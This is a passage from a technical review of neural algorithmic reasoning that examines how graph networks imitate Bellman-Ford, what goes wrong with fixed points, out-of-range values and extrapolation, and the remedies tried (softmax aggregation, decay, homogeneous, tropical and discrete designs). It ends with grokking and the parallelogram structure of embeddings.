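$$H^{*} = P_{U,E}(H^{*})$$

where $H^{*}$ contains the final hidden states of all nodes and $P$ is the processor. The node inputs $U$ and the edge inputs $E$ stay constant during a run, so each graph gives the processor a different update rule and can have its own fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged. Supplying these inputs at every step is important. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proved that looped networks that receive their input only at the start can't have fixed points that depend strongly on it.

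A fixed point is an attractor only if nearby states return to it. To test this, a researcher could push the states for one graph off their path and check whether they return. The noise experiment is similar, but it measured only accuracy.

Bellman-Ford itself passes this test only when the error makes a distance too long. The correct distance to A in the original example is 0.60. If an error raises it to 0.65, the next round compares 0.65 with the two routes, 0.70 and 0.60, and restores the correct value. If an error lowers it to 0.55, that value stays forever, because the algorithm keeps the shortest distance found so far for each town. Towns beyond A may then receive distances that are too short. A version that ignored each town's previous distance and recomputed it from its neighbours' distances, with the start held at 0, would correct both kinds of error.

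A network that closely imitated the standard algorithm would have the same weakness. Each extra step could introduce a small error that makes a distance too low, and nothing in the algorithm would raise it again.

### Stopping early and running on

Mirjanić and colleagues also ran the network for fewer or more steps than the algorithm needs. Stopping early lowered accuracy sharply. Running extra steps lowered it less, and they describe the end state as somewhat unstable.

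They take the damage from early stopping as a sign that the network follows Bellman-Ford closely and handles each new town at the same step as the algorithm. But any network that sends messages only along roads moves information one road per step. If the best route to a town has four roads, the network needs four steps to account for the whole route, whatever algorithm it has learned.

Running the network after the algorithm has finished makes its answers worse, which suggests that the hidden states don't settle into a true attractor that decodes to the right answer. This may be partly because Bellman-Ford only ever lowers its distance estimates. The training data may also contribute, since recorded runs end when the algorithm does and so include very few steps where a finished answer should stay the same.

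Accuracy was also lower on graphs that required more steps. Instability may not be the cause, because longer runs also tend to involve longer distances, on which the network makes errors for other reasons.

The question matters in practice because CLRS-30 gives networks the number of steps to run, even at test time. Mirjanić and colleagues suggest stopping when the states have nearly stopped moving. Based on their own results, this looks risky for LinearPGN, since its answers can get worse while its states hardly move.

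### Networks trained to reach a fixed point

Two projects from 2024 trained networks to run until they reach a fixed point, where their hidden states no longer change. One is described in a post on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference. On Bellman-Ford, its networks often hit the limit of 64 steps during training, although the algorithm takes four or five on average and never more than ten on graphs of the size used. Networks evidently don't easily learn to reach a fixed point from training on an algorithm that does.

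The researchers behind the post then forced the issue by letting each number in a hidden state fall but never rise:

$$z^{(t+1)} = \min\big(z^{(t)},\ z'^{(t+1)}\big)$$

where $z'^{(t+1)}$ is the state that the processor proposes. This helped with Bellman-Ford, on which the network reached 96.4%, compared with 92% for a similar network that knew the number of steps. On breadth-first search it reached only 53.8%, compared with 100%. The rule has the same one-sidedness as Bellman-Ford, since a number that falls too low can never recover. It also interfered with training, because the calculation of the weight updates breaks down when many numbers simply stay where they are.

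Georgiev and colleagues cite the convergence in Mirjanić and colleagues' plots as part of their motivation. Their network uses a general equation solver to find states that the processor leaves unchanged, instead of running the processor step by step. It is trained only on the final answers, without hints. They trained on inputs of 8 to 16 items, tested on inputs of 64, and compared the results with those of a network that had the same processor but ran it for a given number of steps.

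| Task | Given number of steps | Equation solver |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman-Ford | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Shortest paths between all pairs | 52.6% | 52.8% |
| Strongly connected components | 40.8% | 42.0% |
| Sorting | 63.2% | 85.3% |

A network can thus find shortest paths by solving directly for an end state, and on larger graphs it does about as well as one that is given the number of steps to run. On sorting it does much better than that network, and with a looser stopping rule it needed 0.05 seconds per list instead of 1.46. But the solver's steps don't correspond to rounds of the algorithm. A per-step plot would show how the solver reached the answer, and could look smooth and convergent without resembling Bellman-Ford.

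### Loops that solve the problem and loops that don't

A network can find the right answer while its hidden states keep changing. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) studied networks that find the path through a maze, which is also a shortest-path problem. They ran a recurrent network called DT-Net for 3,400 iterations and applied PCA to the last 400 states. On one maze, the states jumped back and forth between two points, and on a larger one they alternated between two separate loops, but DT-Net solved both mazes correctly.

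A decoder maps many hidden states to the same answer, so the states can keep moving as long as they stay within the region that decodes to the right path. A rule that stops the network once its steps become small would never stop the run that alternates between two points, because every step has the same length. Knutson and colleagues also tested a network trained to reach the same end state from different starting states. It consistently settled at a fixed point but was less accurate than DT-Net on the largest mazes.

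DT-Net was trained on mazes of 9 by 9 cells whose start had a single exit. After 3,000 iterations, it solved every test maze of this kind, up to 99 by 99 cells. Extra iterations never lowered its accuracy in those tests, whereas they did lower LinearPGN's. The difference probably comes from DT-Net's training, which ran the network for a random number of iterations and then required a correct answer after another random number, so the network was often trained on states it had already processed. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) attributes the protection against too many iterations to this kind of training combined with supplying the input again at every iteration.

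If the hidden states keep moving, the answer can depend on when the run stops. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) broadens the word "attractor" to cover any stable long-run outcome, with a separate set of outcomes for each input. In *Invariant-Measure Reasoners*, Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026) projected the states of one of that paper's networks onto two principal components as it worked on a maze. The states circled repeatedly in a loop, and the answer alternated between right and wrong along the way. To address this, they averaged the decoder's output over many steps, which made answers more stable and often more accurate on mazes and Sudoku puzzles, even when the states kept moving.

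Hidden states that stop changing don't guarantee a right answer either. In examples from *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026), a wrong answer persists while the states are almost stationary, and a right one appears while they are still moving. Convergence can still accompany right answers on some tasks. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) plots runs on 200 Sudoku puzzles, of which the network solved 93. The solved runs converge to a compact cluster, while the failed ones wander and occupy a different region.

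A run's final state contains little evidence of how the network reached its answer, even when the answer is right. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) proves that several common measurements, such as skipping iterations to see whether the output changes, can't narrow down what the network computed earlier if they are made after it has reached a fixed point. The paper's 64 looped transformers were all perfect on inputs like those in training, but their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0 to 100%. Among networks trained with the same recipe, that accuracy ranged from 10% to 95% depending on the random seed. In Mirjanić and colleagues' plots, the steps blend together from the fifth onwards, so most of the evidence about which algorithm the network runs must come from the first four.

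## What happens when values leave the training range?

The plots of Bellman-Ford runs don't show which runs ended in wrong answers. Mirjanić and colleagues counted the errors separately and found that many involved long distances.

### Long distances in sparse graphs

Mirjanić and colleagues generated random graphs by joining each pair of towns by a road with probability $p$ and giving every road a length between 0 and 1. They trained LinearPGN, their simplified network, on graphs in which $p$ averaged 0.5. When they tested it on graphs with $p = 0.25$, its accuracy fell from 93% to 87%. Routes are longer when there are fewer roads to choose from, and they report that the average distance rose from 0.15 to 1.1. Sparseness alone probably doesn't explain such a large rise. In large random graphs of $n$ towns, the average distance is roughly $\ln n/(np)$, so halving $p$ should only about double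 it. The two averages may come from graphs of different sizes.

Shrinking all the road lengths in the sparse graphs returned accuracy to its earlier level. This leaves the map, the number of steps and every choice that Bellman-Ford makes unchanged, so it would not have helped if the network had failed because sparse graphs need more steps. The cause was therefore the size of the numbers. Before the change, every road length was within the training range, and only the sums of several lengths were unusually large.

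A six-point drop is modest for a network whose accuracy varied by more than three points in the noise experiment. The pattern of errors by distance is more convincing. Mirjanić and colleagues grouped the towns by the distance the network predicted. The error rate rose steadily between 0.75 and 1.5, and above 1.5 every answer was wrong. This grouping exaggerates the effect somewhat, because a network that picks a detour also tends to predict too long a distance. But errors increased with the true distance too. The study does not include the obvious remedy of adding sparse graphs to the training set.

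### Right answers that the network later changed

To check whether LinearPGN had learned a simpler algorithm than Bellman-Ford, Mirjanić and colleagues compared its answers with those of Bellman-Ford and three faulty versions. Greedy-Ford compares single roads instead of whole distances, Decay-Ford multiplies distances by a constant, and Noisy-Ford adds small random errors to them. The network's answers matched Bellman-Ford's best, Decay-Ford's and Noisy-Ford's nearly as well, and Greedy-Ford's much less. The network evidently compares whole distances, but its final answers can't show how it does so.

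Most of the network's wrong answers had been right at an earlier step. Only about 1% of towns never had the correct pointer. Bellman-Ford never replaces a shortest route once it has found one, so the network departs from the algorithm when it changes a correct pointer.

Triplet-GMPNN, the stronger network, can also change right answers to wrong ones. In one example with ten towns, all the pointers it had found were correct after four steps, but three of them changed to wrong neighbours on the fifth and last step. The competing routes had similar predicted distances, such as 1.41 and 1.45, and Mirjanić and colleagues conclude that the network has trouble comparing close values. Large values are a less likely cause, because Triplet-GMPNN generally handles long distances correctly. LinearPGN does not, so its late changes could involve both problems. Testing LinearPGN on pairs of short distances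 and pairs of long distances, with the same small gap within each pair, would show how much each problem contributes.

### Softmax aggregation

Mirjanić and colleagues blame the errors on close values on the maximum that combines the messages. During training, corrections flow back only through the largest message. If two messages are nearly tied and the wrong one wins, the other gets no correction. They therefore replaced the maximum with a weighted average, computed separately for each number in the hidden state:

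$$z_i = \sum_j \frac{e^{m_{ji}/T}}{\sum_k e^{m_{ki}/T}}\, m_{ji}$$

Here $m_{ji}$ is the message from node $j$ to node $i$, and $T$ is the temperature. As $T$ approaches zero, the result approaches the maximum, and as $T$ grows, it approaches the plain average. They set $T$ to 0.01.

Suppose a node receives two messages that contain negated distances, and the larger one is −0.60. The last two columns show how much the result changes per unit of change in each message. Training uses these rates to make corrections.

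| Smaller message | Weights | Result | Effect of larger | Effect of smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.61 | 0.73 and 0.27 | −0.603 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| −0.62 | 0.88 and 0.12 | −0.602 | 1.09 | −0.09 |
| −0.70 | over 0.9999 and under 0.0001 | −0.600 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With a maximum, the effects would be 1 and 0 in every row. With softmax, raising the smaller message raises the average only when the two messages differ by less than about 0.013. Beyond that, the effect is negative, because raising the smaller message also increases its weight, which pulls the average down. Mirjanić and colleagues' explanation for the benefit of softmax is therefore incomplete at best.

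Softmax aggregation still worked well, with 96.5% accuracy on the sparse graphs and predictions that followed long distances more closely. The change was meant to help with close comparisons, yet it fixed most of the failure on out-of-range values, and the study doesn't establish why. Softmax attention blurs on long lists, but that is a smaller risk here because a temperature of 0.01 multiplies every difference by 100.

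### Shrinking the states at every step

To handle large values, they multiply the hidden states by 0.9 at every step, so that slightly oversized values move back into the training range. They call this processor decay.

Decay can interfere with the algorithm. Suppose a direct road from S to A has length 0.62, and the roads from S to B and from B to A each have length 0.30. After one round, A has a distance of 0.62 and B has 0.30. If the hidden states store these distances directly, decay turns them into 0.558 and 0.27. In the next round the route through B measures 0.27 + 0.30 = 0.57, which is more than 0.558, so the algorithm keeps the direct road even though the route through B is shorter (0.60 against 0.62). Decay-Ford makes this mistake. Training could teach the processor to enlarge the states again, but that would cancel the decay.

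Decay didn't fix the range failure. Nearly all answers with a predicted distance below 1 were right, and nearly all above 1.2 were wrong. Because the boundary is sharp, a user could reject any answer above it, but the network still couldn't handle long distances.

### Results on thirty algorithms

Mirjanić and colleagues then tested both changes on CLRS-30 with Triplet-GMPNN, training each version five times.

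| | Unmodified | Softmax | Decay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the four versions | 11 tasks | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Better than unmodified | | 15 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

(By the detailed results, one of the 11 tasks belongs to the combination instead, which also beat the unmodified network on 12 tasks rather than 11.)

They report improvements on the majority of algorithms because one or another of the three modified versions came first on 19 tasks. But if those three and the unmodified network were equally good, the unmodified network would come first on only about 7 or 8 tasks, and it did better than that. In one-to-one comparisons, the softmax version beat the unmodified network on exactly half of the tasks, and the versions with decay each beat it on fewer than half.

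The averages also hide large differences between runs.

| Task | Unmodified | Softmax | Decay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman-Ford | 98.7% | 98.8% | 84.5% | 99.0% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 8.6% | 25.8% | 18.9% | 32.5% |
| Bubble sort | 66.3% | 56.2% | 46.7% | 55.5% |
| Insertion sort | 69.4% | 61.2% | 54.8% | 61.7% |
| Heapsort | 42.8% | 40.2% | 28.1% | 16.3% |
| Quicksort | 43.5% | 49.2% | 31.8% | 46.5% |

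On Bellman-Ford, the gains from softmax and from the combination are smaller than the spread between runs. Decay averages 84.5% with a spread of 31.5 points, which four runs near 98.6% and one near 28% would produce. A separate three-run test with the same decay factor gave 98.8%, so decay probably makes training fail occasionally rather than lowering accuracy every time. The clearest gain is on Floyd-Warshall, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs of towns. The combination's range there doesn't overlap with the unmodified network's, but two thirds of the combination's answers are still wrong.

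Both changes lowered accuracy on bubble sort, insertion sort and heapsort, although many of those ranges overlap too. Sorting doesn't add numbers up, so decay has no growth to counteract. Sorting also takes many steps, and decay shrinks stored numbers at each one. Unless the network keeps refreshing it, a number in a hidden state keeps 59% of its size after five steps, but only 0.1% after the 63 or so steps that insertion sort takes on a test list.

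The changes did somewhat better on a plainer message-passing network, where softmax and decay each beat the unmodified version on 18 of 30 tasks. Chance would produce a result at least that good about 18% of the time. Decay helped with bubble sort, insertion sort and heapsort on this network, so the losses aren't a general property of sorting.

### Two networks with similar plots

Triplet-GMPNN handled distances above 1 correctly on Bellman-Ford without any changes, and Mirjanić and colleagues think this is why it was more accurate than LinearPGN. But the PCA plots of the two networks look alike, with slightly more explained variance for Triplet-GMPNN, so a reader couldn't tell from the plots alone which network fails on those distances.

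The evidence for both weaknesses comes from counting errors by distance and following the answers of individual towns, although the paper presents the weaknesses as results of its latent space analysis. The plots showed clusters of similar runs and apparent convergence to an end state. Pooling a whole graph into one vector also hides the relevant detail, because the failure concerns particular towns. A plot of individual towns' states, coloured by distance, would have been more likely to reveal the failure.

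The study of symmetries was more useful than the pictures. Mirjanić and colleagues had scaled the road lengths to draw a curve in latent space, and the same scaling later became the test that isolated value range as the cause.

### Straight lines beyond the data

A general theory of what networks do outside their training range appeared before this study. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, analysed networks built with ReLUs. With one input and one hidden layer, such a network computes

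$$f(x) = c + \sum_i a_i \max(0,\, w_i x + b_i)$$

Each term is made of two straight pieces that meet at $x = -b_i/w_i$. Beyond the last bend, the whole function is a straight line. The bends could lie far outside the data, but Xu and colleagues proved that, for very wide two-layer networks trained in very small steps, the function quickly becomes straight along any direction from the origin. In experiments with ordinary networks, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range almost perfectly.

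Suppose a network learns $x^2$ from values between 0 and 1 by joining the correct values at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 with straight lines. The last line has a slope of 5/3 and continues past 1. At $x = 2$, the network therefore gives 1 + 5/3, or about 2.7, instead of 4, and the error keeps growing as $x$ increases.

A network can therefore extrapolate well only if the part it has to learn is close to linear. This is another reason a built-in minimum suits Bellman-Ford. The network then has to learn only addition, which is linear, whereas a network that sums its messages also has to imitate the minimum, which is nonlinear. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, networks with a built-in minimum did far better on larger graphs and new road lengths. The built-in operation mattered much less on inputs like the training ones, because an ordinary network can approximate a minimum within a limited range.

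The training data also has to be varied enough. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide network learns a linear function everywhere if its training inputs cover every direction from the origin. Distances and road lengths are never negative, so shortest-path data doesn't meet this condition, although the test inputs aren't negative either. In their shortest-path experiments, errors were highest when the training graphs were very sparse or very dense. This fits LinearPGN's failure, since it was trained on mostly dense graphs.

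But the theory doesn't fully explain that failure, because LinearPGN has no ReLUs and its messages are linear functions, so it seems well suited to extrapolation. It takes 128 separate maxima at each node, and these can introduce bends just as ReLUs do. The network could represent the correct solution, but the training examples didn't require it, so training may have found a combination that is accurate at common distances but isn't exact addition.

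Later proofs give stronger guarantees. Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, show that a graph network trained on a finite set of small examples can approximate certain algorithms on graphs of any size. Their argument needs training examples so closely spaced that every possible input $x$ lies within a distance $r$ of some example $x_i$. If $f$ is the network and $f^*$ the algorithm, then

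$$|f(x) - f^*(x)| \leq |f(x) - f(x_i)| + |f(x_i) - f^*(x_i)| + |f^*(x_i) - f^*(x)|$$

The middle term is the training error. The outer terms are small as long as neither function changes too steeply, and an added penalty in training limits the network's steepness. A finite number of examples can be this closely spaced only if the input values are bounded, so the guarantee of Wittig and colleagues covers larger graphs but not input values that grow without limit, such as road lengths. For Bellman-Ford, *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) proves that sparse networks learn the algorithm itself.

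### Rare values inside the range

Values inside the training range can also cause errors. In Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi's breadth-first search experiment, too many neighbours made some networks mark nodes as reached too early. To measure the effect, they gave every node the same false neighbour count and recorded when one of the failing networks made its first mistake.

| Neighbour count given to the network | First mistake |
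|---|---|
| about 13 | step 48 |
| about 15 | step 16 |
| 20 | step 4 |
| 24 | step 2 |

In training, 99% of nodes had at most 11 neighbours and none had more than 15. The first two rows are therefore inside the training range or at its edge, but training hardly covered that part. The same false count of about 15 made all six failing networks make errors on sparse mazes, which they had solved perfectly before. This is a cleaner test than changing the graphs, because the rest of the input stays the same.

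The hidden state carried the error. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi reset it to zero every four steps but kept the record of reached nodes, five of the six networks recovered completely. Their measurements suggest that an unusual input pushes the state a little further at each step until the decoder's answer changes, though runs on small graphs end before that happens.

Removing the neighbour count stopped the failures, but replacing the average over neighbours with a sum caused failures again in 15 of 23 networks, because a sum also grows with the number of neighbours. The most practical remedy was adding 200 dense graphs to the 6,000 training graphs, after which every network solved every test graph. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi recommend checking the range of each input and each combined message before testing on larger graphs.

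### Networks that ignore scale

Some designs make the scale of the numbers irrelevant. Požgaj, Georgiev and colleagues (2025), in *KNARsack*, trained networks on the knapsack problem, in which items have weights and values, and the task is to pack the greatest total value within a weight limit. The standard algorithm fills a table with the best total for each capacity. These totals grow as items are added, and the network predicted values that were too low once they exceeded those in training. Požgaj and colleagues mention decay as a possible remedy but chose a homogeneous processor, for which

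$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x) \quad \text{for every } \alpha > 0$$

When the inputs to a ReLU or a maximum are scaled up, its output scales by the same factor. Adding a constant breaks this, so the constants were removed from every layer, along with the steps that normalise or gate the states. If every input to the network is ten times larger, every output is exactly ten times larger, and all comparisons come out the same.

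Both versions were trained on problems with at most 16 items and a capacity of at most 16. The scores below measure how well the networks predict whether to take each item. A perfect score is 1.

| Items and capacity | Standard | Standard, values × 10 | Homogeneous | Homogeneous, values × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 16 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 64 and 16 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
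| 64 and 64 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The larger values don't affect the homogeneous network, as the formula guarantees. It also does better with 64 items at their original values, presumably because the totals are larger than in training. But no version of the full system found a completely correct packing with 64 items and a capacity of 64, so value range wasn't the only obstacle.

In a homogeneous shortest-path network, multiplying every edge weight by the same factor would move the pooled hidden states along a straight line through the origin. LinearPGN's states followed a curve instead. The curve suggested that the network was sensitive to scale, but it couldn't show on its own that accuracy would suffer.

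### Tropical attention

Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical Attention*, built a transformer around maxima and additions, the operations of what mathematicians call tropical algebra. An ordinary attention head averages the values, whereas a tropical head computes

$$c_i = \max_j \left( s_{ij} + v_j \right)$$

where $v_j$ is the value of item $j$ and $s_{ij}$ its attention score. With the signs reversed, this is Bellman-Ford's update, and Hashemi and colleagues proved that layers of such heads can carry out algorithms of this kind. The score depends on the differences between the entries of a query and a key, and doesn't change if the same number is added to all of them. Each layer first takes the logarithm of its inputs, so multiplying them all by a constant becomes adding a constant, which the score ignores.

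Hashemi and colleagues tested models on eleven tasks with numbers from a wider range than in training, such as −10 to 10 instead of −5 to 5. Their design beat both an ordinary transformer and one that sharpens its softmax on eight of the tasks. On Quickselect, which finds the $k$-th smallest number in a list, it scored 44% and the other two scored 0%. On deciding whether some of the numbers add up to a target, it scored 72%, compared with 30% and 38% for the other two.

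It didn't have the lowest error on Floyd-Warshall, the shortest-path task that most closely resembles its formula. Its squared error was 59.4, compared with 58.2 for the sharpened softmax and 81.4 for the ordinary transformer. The logarithm may be part of the reason, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the original numbers, while path lengths have to be added. The network must therefore first learn a suitable transformation of the distances, and the one it learns may be accurate only within the training range. The results table has no error bars, so a difference as small as 1.2 may be due to chance.

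### Keeping numbers out of the hidden state

The most reliable designs keep numbers out of the hidden states. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova allow each node and edge only a few states. Distances and other numbers stay in a separate channel, where ordinary code compares and adds them. For each node, the code marks the incoming edge with the smallest or largest number, and the network can use this mark to choose between edges whose states are otherwise equal. The network can also trigger operations that keep a number, increase it by one or send it along an edge. Because it never has to represent the numbers themselves, it can handle 1,000 as easily as 0.1.

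Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes and tested on graphs of up to 1,600. On shortest paths, a standard pointer graph network chose the right pointer for 84.5% of nodes in the largest graphs but didn't solve any graph completely. The discrete network solved all of them, and was also perfect on five other tasks. In the discrete network, each node receives a message from exactly one neighbour, so its next state depends on a short list of possible combinations. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked every combination, which guarantees correct answers on graphs of any size. A PCA plot of these states would show only a handful of distinct points.

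The discrete network, however, needs much of the algorithm supplied in advance, because it learns from hints that specify every state at every step. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained it on breadth-first search without hints, it never reached perfect accuracy. Networks with $k$ states tended to use them to number the first $k$ rings of neighbours and then failed on more distant nodes, so their range was again limited, even without continuous numbers.

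Mylonas and Spyropoulos built a similar network for insertion sort. They trained it on lists of 16 numbers, and it sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers. Ordinary code compares neighbouring numbers for the network, because Mylonas and Spyropoulos expected a learned comparison to fail outside the training range. The network learns only when to swap and how to move through the list. It still needed an extra training signal for when each insertion is finished, and without that signal it sorted no lists correctly, even at the training length.

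Exact learning is also possible when the network handles the digits itself. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves that very wide graph networks can learn exact algorithms from a small set of binary instructions, although the fixed size of their vectors limits how large a graph they can process. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) removes the limit on input length. Its networks exactly learn addition, multiplication, and a universal interpreter, which can run any other program. The paper also argues that inputs and final answers alone are not enough for exact learning in general, so the choice of training data is essential.

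## Does ordered structure bring about generalisation?

Most of the plots described so far come from networks that had finished training. They can't show whether order in the embeddings makes a network answer new inputs correctly or merely accompanies correct answers. Researchers have therefore tracked this order and accuracy on new inputs during training, mostly on small arithmetic tasks where networks memorise and generalise at different times.

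Some networks fit their training data and only much later become accurate on new data, a delay called grokking. Researchers discovered it in 2022 in small transformers. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026), Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues describe a typical case. They trained transformers on 30% of the sums modulo 197, where counting restarts at 0 after 196. The networks got nearly all the training sums right within a few thousand steps, but test accuracy rose only around steps 15,000 to 20,000.

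These experiments test networks on new pairs of numbers they have already seen in training. In Tang and colleagues' training set, each number occurs in about 118 pairs. Because these networks take one-hot input rather than the bit vectors Yan and colleagues use, the results don't extend to held-out numbers.

### Parallelograms

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, argued that structured embeddings are the source of generalisation. Their argument uses a deliberately simple network that learns ordinary addition. It looks up a vector for each of two numbers, adds the vectors, and passes the result to a decoder:

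$$(i, j) \;\mapsto\; \text{Dec}(E_i + E_j)$$

Here $E_i$ is the embedding of $i$, and training adjusts both the embeddings and the decoder. In one version, the decoder must output a random target vector for each possible sum, so knowing the targets for 8 and 10 doesn't help find the target for 9.

Four numbers form a parallelogram if, up to a small tolerance,

$$E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n$$

If this holds for 5, 9, 6 and 8, a network that has learned that 6 + 8 = 14 will also output 14 for 5 + 9, even if that pair was not in the training data, because the decoder receives the same vector for both.

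Liu and colleagues proved two propositions about such parallelograms. Proposition 1 is that a network with zero training error has no misleading ones. If $E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n$ although $i + j \neq m + n$, the decoder gives the same output for both pairs, but zero error requires different outputs. The proof applies only when both pairs are in the training data. A misleading parallelogram that involves a held-out pair could still exist, and it would produce a wrong answer.

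Proposition 2 explains why correct parallelograms form. Suppose the training data contain $(i, j)$ and $(m, n)$ with the same sum, the training error is zero, and the decoder never gives the same output for two different inputs. The decoder must give the same output for both pairs, so its inputs for the two pairs must be equal, and $E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n$.

The condition on the decoder is strong. A real decoder can learn to give the same output for many different inputs, and Liu and colleagues found that trained networks usually form far fewer parallelograms than the ideal network would. They also use this flexibility to explain grokking, arguing that if the decoder learns much faster than the embeddings, it memorises the training pairs before the embeddings become orderly.

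To measure order, they count the correct parallelograms in a set of embeddings $R$ and divide by the number possible. They call the result the representation quality index:

$$\text{RQI}(R) = \frac{|P(R)|}{|P_0|}$$

The numbers 0 to 3 allow only three parallelograms, from 0 + 2 = 1 + 1, 0 + 3 = 1 + 2 and 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. Embeddings that satisfy just one of these equations score 1/3. Embeddings evenly spaced on a straight line score 1, and random vectors almost always score 0.

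### An example with six numbers

The numbers 0 to 5 form 21 pairs, ignoring order and including each number paired with itself. Liu and colleagues show how a few of these pairs can force an ideal network to arrange all six numbers on a line.

| Training pairs | Equation | Effect on the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 | $E_0 + E_4 = E_1 + E_3$ | The step from 1 to 4 equals the step from 0 to 3 |
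| 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 | $E_1 + E_5 = E_2 + E_4$ | The step from 2 to 5 is the same again |
| 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 | $E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1$ | 1 lies midway between 0 and 2 |
| 2 + 4 and 3 + 3 | $E_2 + E_4 = 2E_3$ | 3 lies midway between 2 and 4 |

The top two equations together give $E_0 + E_5 = E_2 + E_3$, so a network that also trained on 0 + 5 would get 2 + 3 right. Now write $b$ for the step from 0 to 1 and $v$ for the step from 0 to 3. By the third row of the table, the embeddings are

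$$E_0,\;\; E_0 + b,\;\; E_0 + 2b,\;\; E_0 + v,\;\; E_0 + b + v,\;\; E_0 + 2b + v$$

which form two parallel rows of three. The last equation says that $2(E_0 + v) = (E_0 + 2b) + (E_0 + b + v)$, which simplifies to $v = 3b$. All six numbers therefore lie on one line at equal distances. Liu and colleagues count eight training pairs, but 2 + 4 appears twice, so seven are enough.

Even with the embeddings in a perfect line, the network may not answer every pair correctly. The seven pairs have sums of 2, 4 and 6, and the only other pair with one of these sums is 2 + 2. The network could therefore answer only 8 of the 21 pairs, because training never gave the decoder a target for sums such as 5 or 9. Answering all 21 takes at least 15 training pairs. Eleven are needed to cover each possible sum once, and four more to supply the equations that fix the line. Ordered embeddings let the network apply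 a known answer to other pairs with the same sum, but it must first learn that answer from the training data.

### A threshold at 40% of the data

For the numbers 0 to 9, which form 55 pairs, Liu and colleagues calculated how likely a random training set is to force the embeddings onto a line. The probability rises sharply when the training set contains around 40% of the pairs. In their experiments, the number of steps needed to reach a quality index above 0.95 also changed abruptly at about the same point.

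The threshold applies to the embeddings, not to accuracy. The pairs 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 8 + 9 and 9 + 9 each have a sum that no other pair has. If one of them is missing from training, the network can get it right only by luck, however orderly its embeddings are.

They also predicted how quickly order develops, by supposing that the embeddings move so as to reduce

$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\text{average of } |E_i + E_j - E_m - E_n|^2}{\sum_k |E_k|^2}$$

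where the average covers training pairs with equal sums. The denominator removes any benefit from simply shrinking all the vectors. Under this rule, departures from a line die away exponentially, and the slowest of them sets the time to generalise. Larger training sets speed it up. Real networks showed the same trend, but the step counts matched only roughly, perhaps because the rule leaves out the decoder.

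The most direct evidence comes from networks with one-dimensional embeddings. For each network, Liu and colleagues counted the pairs that were either in the training data or linked to a training pair by a parallelogram. This count closely matched the network's accuracy.

They don't expect the match to hold in higher dimensions. The numbers might form a line in one direction and be scattered in all the others, which would put the index near zero, but a decoder that ignored the scatter could still add correctly.

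Circles, which networks often form for modular addition, don't fit the definition either. On a clock face with a radius of 1, the vectors for 1 and 5 add up to a vector of length 1 that points to 3. The vectors for 2 and 4 also add up to a vector that points to 3, but its length is 1.73. Because the lengths differ, the four points don't form a parallelogram, even though 1 + 5 = 2 + 4. A perfect circle with an odd number of points contains no parallelograms. The decoder can still generalise if it responds only to direction, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the definition would have to be broadened for such decoders.

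### Arithmetic, distances and comparisons

In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) argue that visible order usually comes after generalisation. They trained one-layer transformers on three kinds of task.

| | Modular arithmetic | Graph distances | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Two numbers from 0 to 112 | Two nodes of a fixed graph | Two people and a relation, such as "taller" |
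| Answer | Result of one of six operations | Number of edges on the shortest path | True or false |
| Share used for training | 30% | 80% | 20% |
| Shape in PCA plots | Circles | The shape of the graph | A grid ordered by the attributes |

The graphs had between 49 and 343 nodes and included paths, cycles, lattices and a hypercube. The comparison task used 49 people with two attributes, or 27 with three.

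Comparison is the closest of these tasks to sorting. The network receives only statements about who is taller than whom, yet it arranges the people by height. These statements determine the order but not the distances between heights, so any even spacing in the grid must come from the way the network learns.

The task determines how the numbers are arranged, so they need not appear in order of size. For modular multiplication, Hwang and Park's analysis predicts a circle on which the numbers appear in the order of successive powers of a single number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 give the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5.

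### Memorisation, symmetry and geometry

Hwang and Park use "symmetry" to mean a rule that connects the answers to different inputs. For addition, the rules are $x + y = y + x$ and $(x + y) + z = x + (y + z)$. Such rules can fill in missing answers. If a network has learned that 2 + 3 = 5, 5 + 4 = 9 and 3 + 4 = 7, then the second rule gives 2 + 7 = 9. The first rule alone wouldn't be enough, because when 30% of the pairs are in the training set, only about 30% of the held-out pairs appear there in reverse order.

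Hwang and Park divide training into three stages:

1. **Memorisation.** Training accuracy reaches 100%.
2. **Symmetry acquisition.** The network's answers increasingly obey the rules, and test accuracy rises to 100%.
3. **Geometric organisation.** The embeddings settle into fewer dimensions, and a regular shape appears in the PCA plot.

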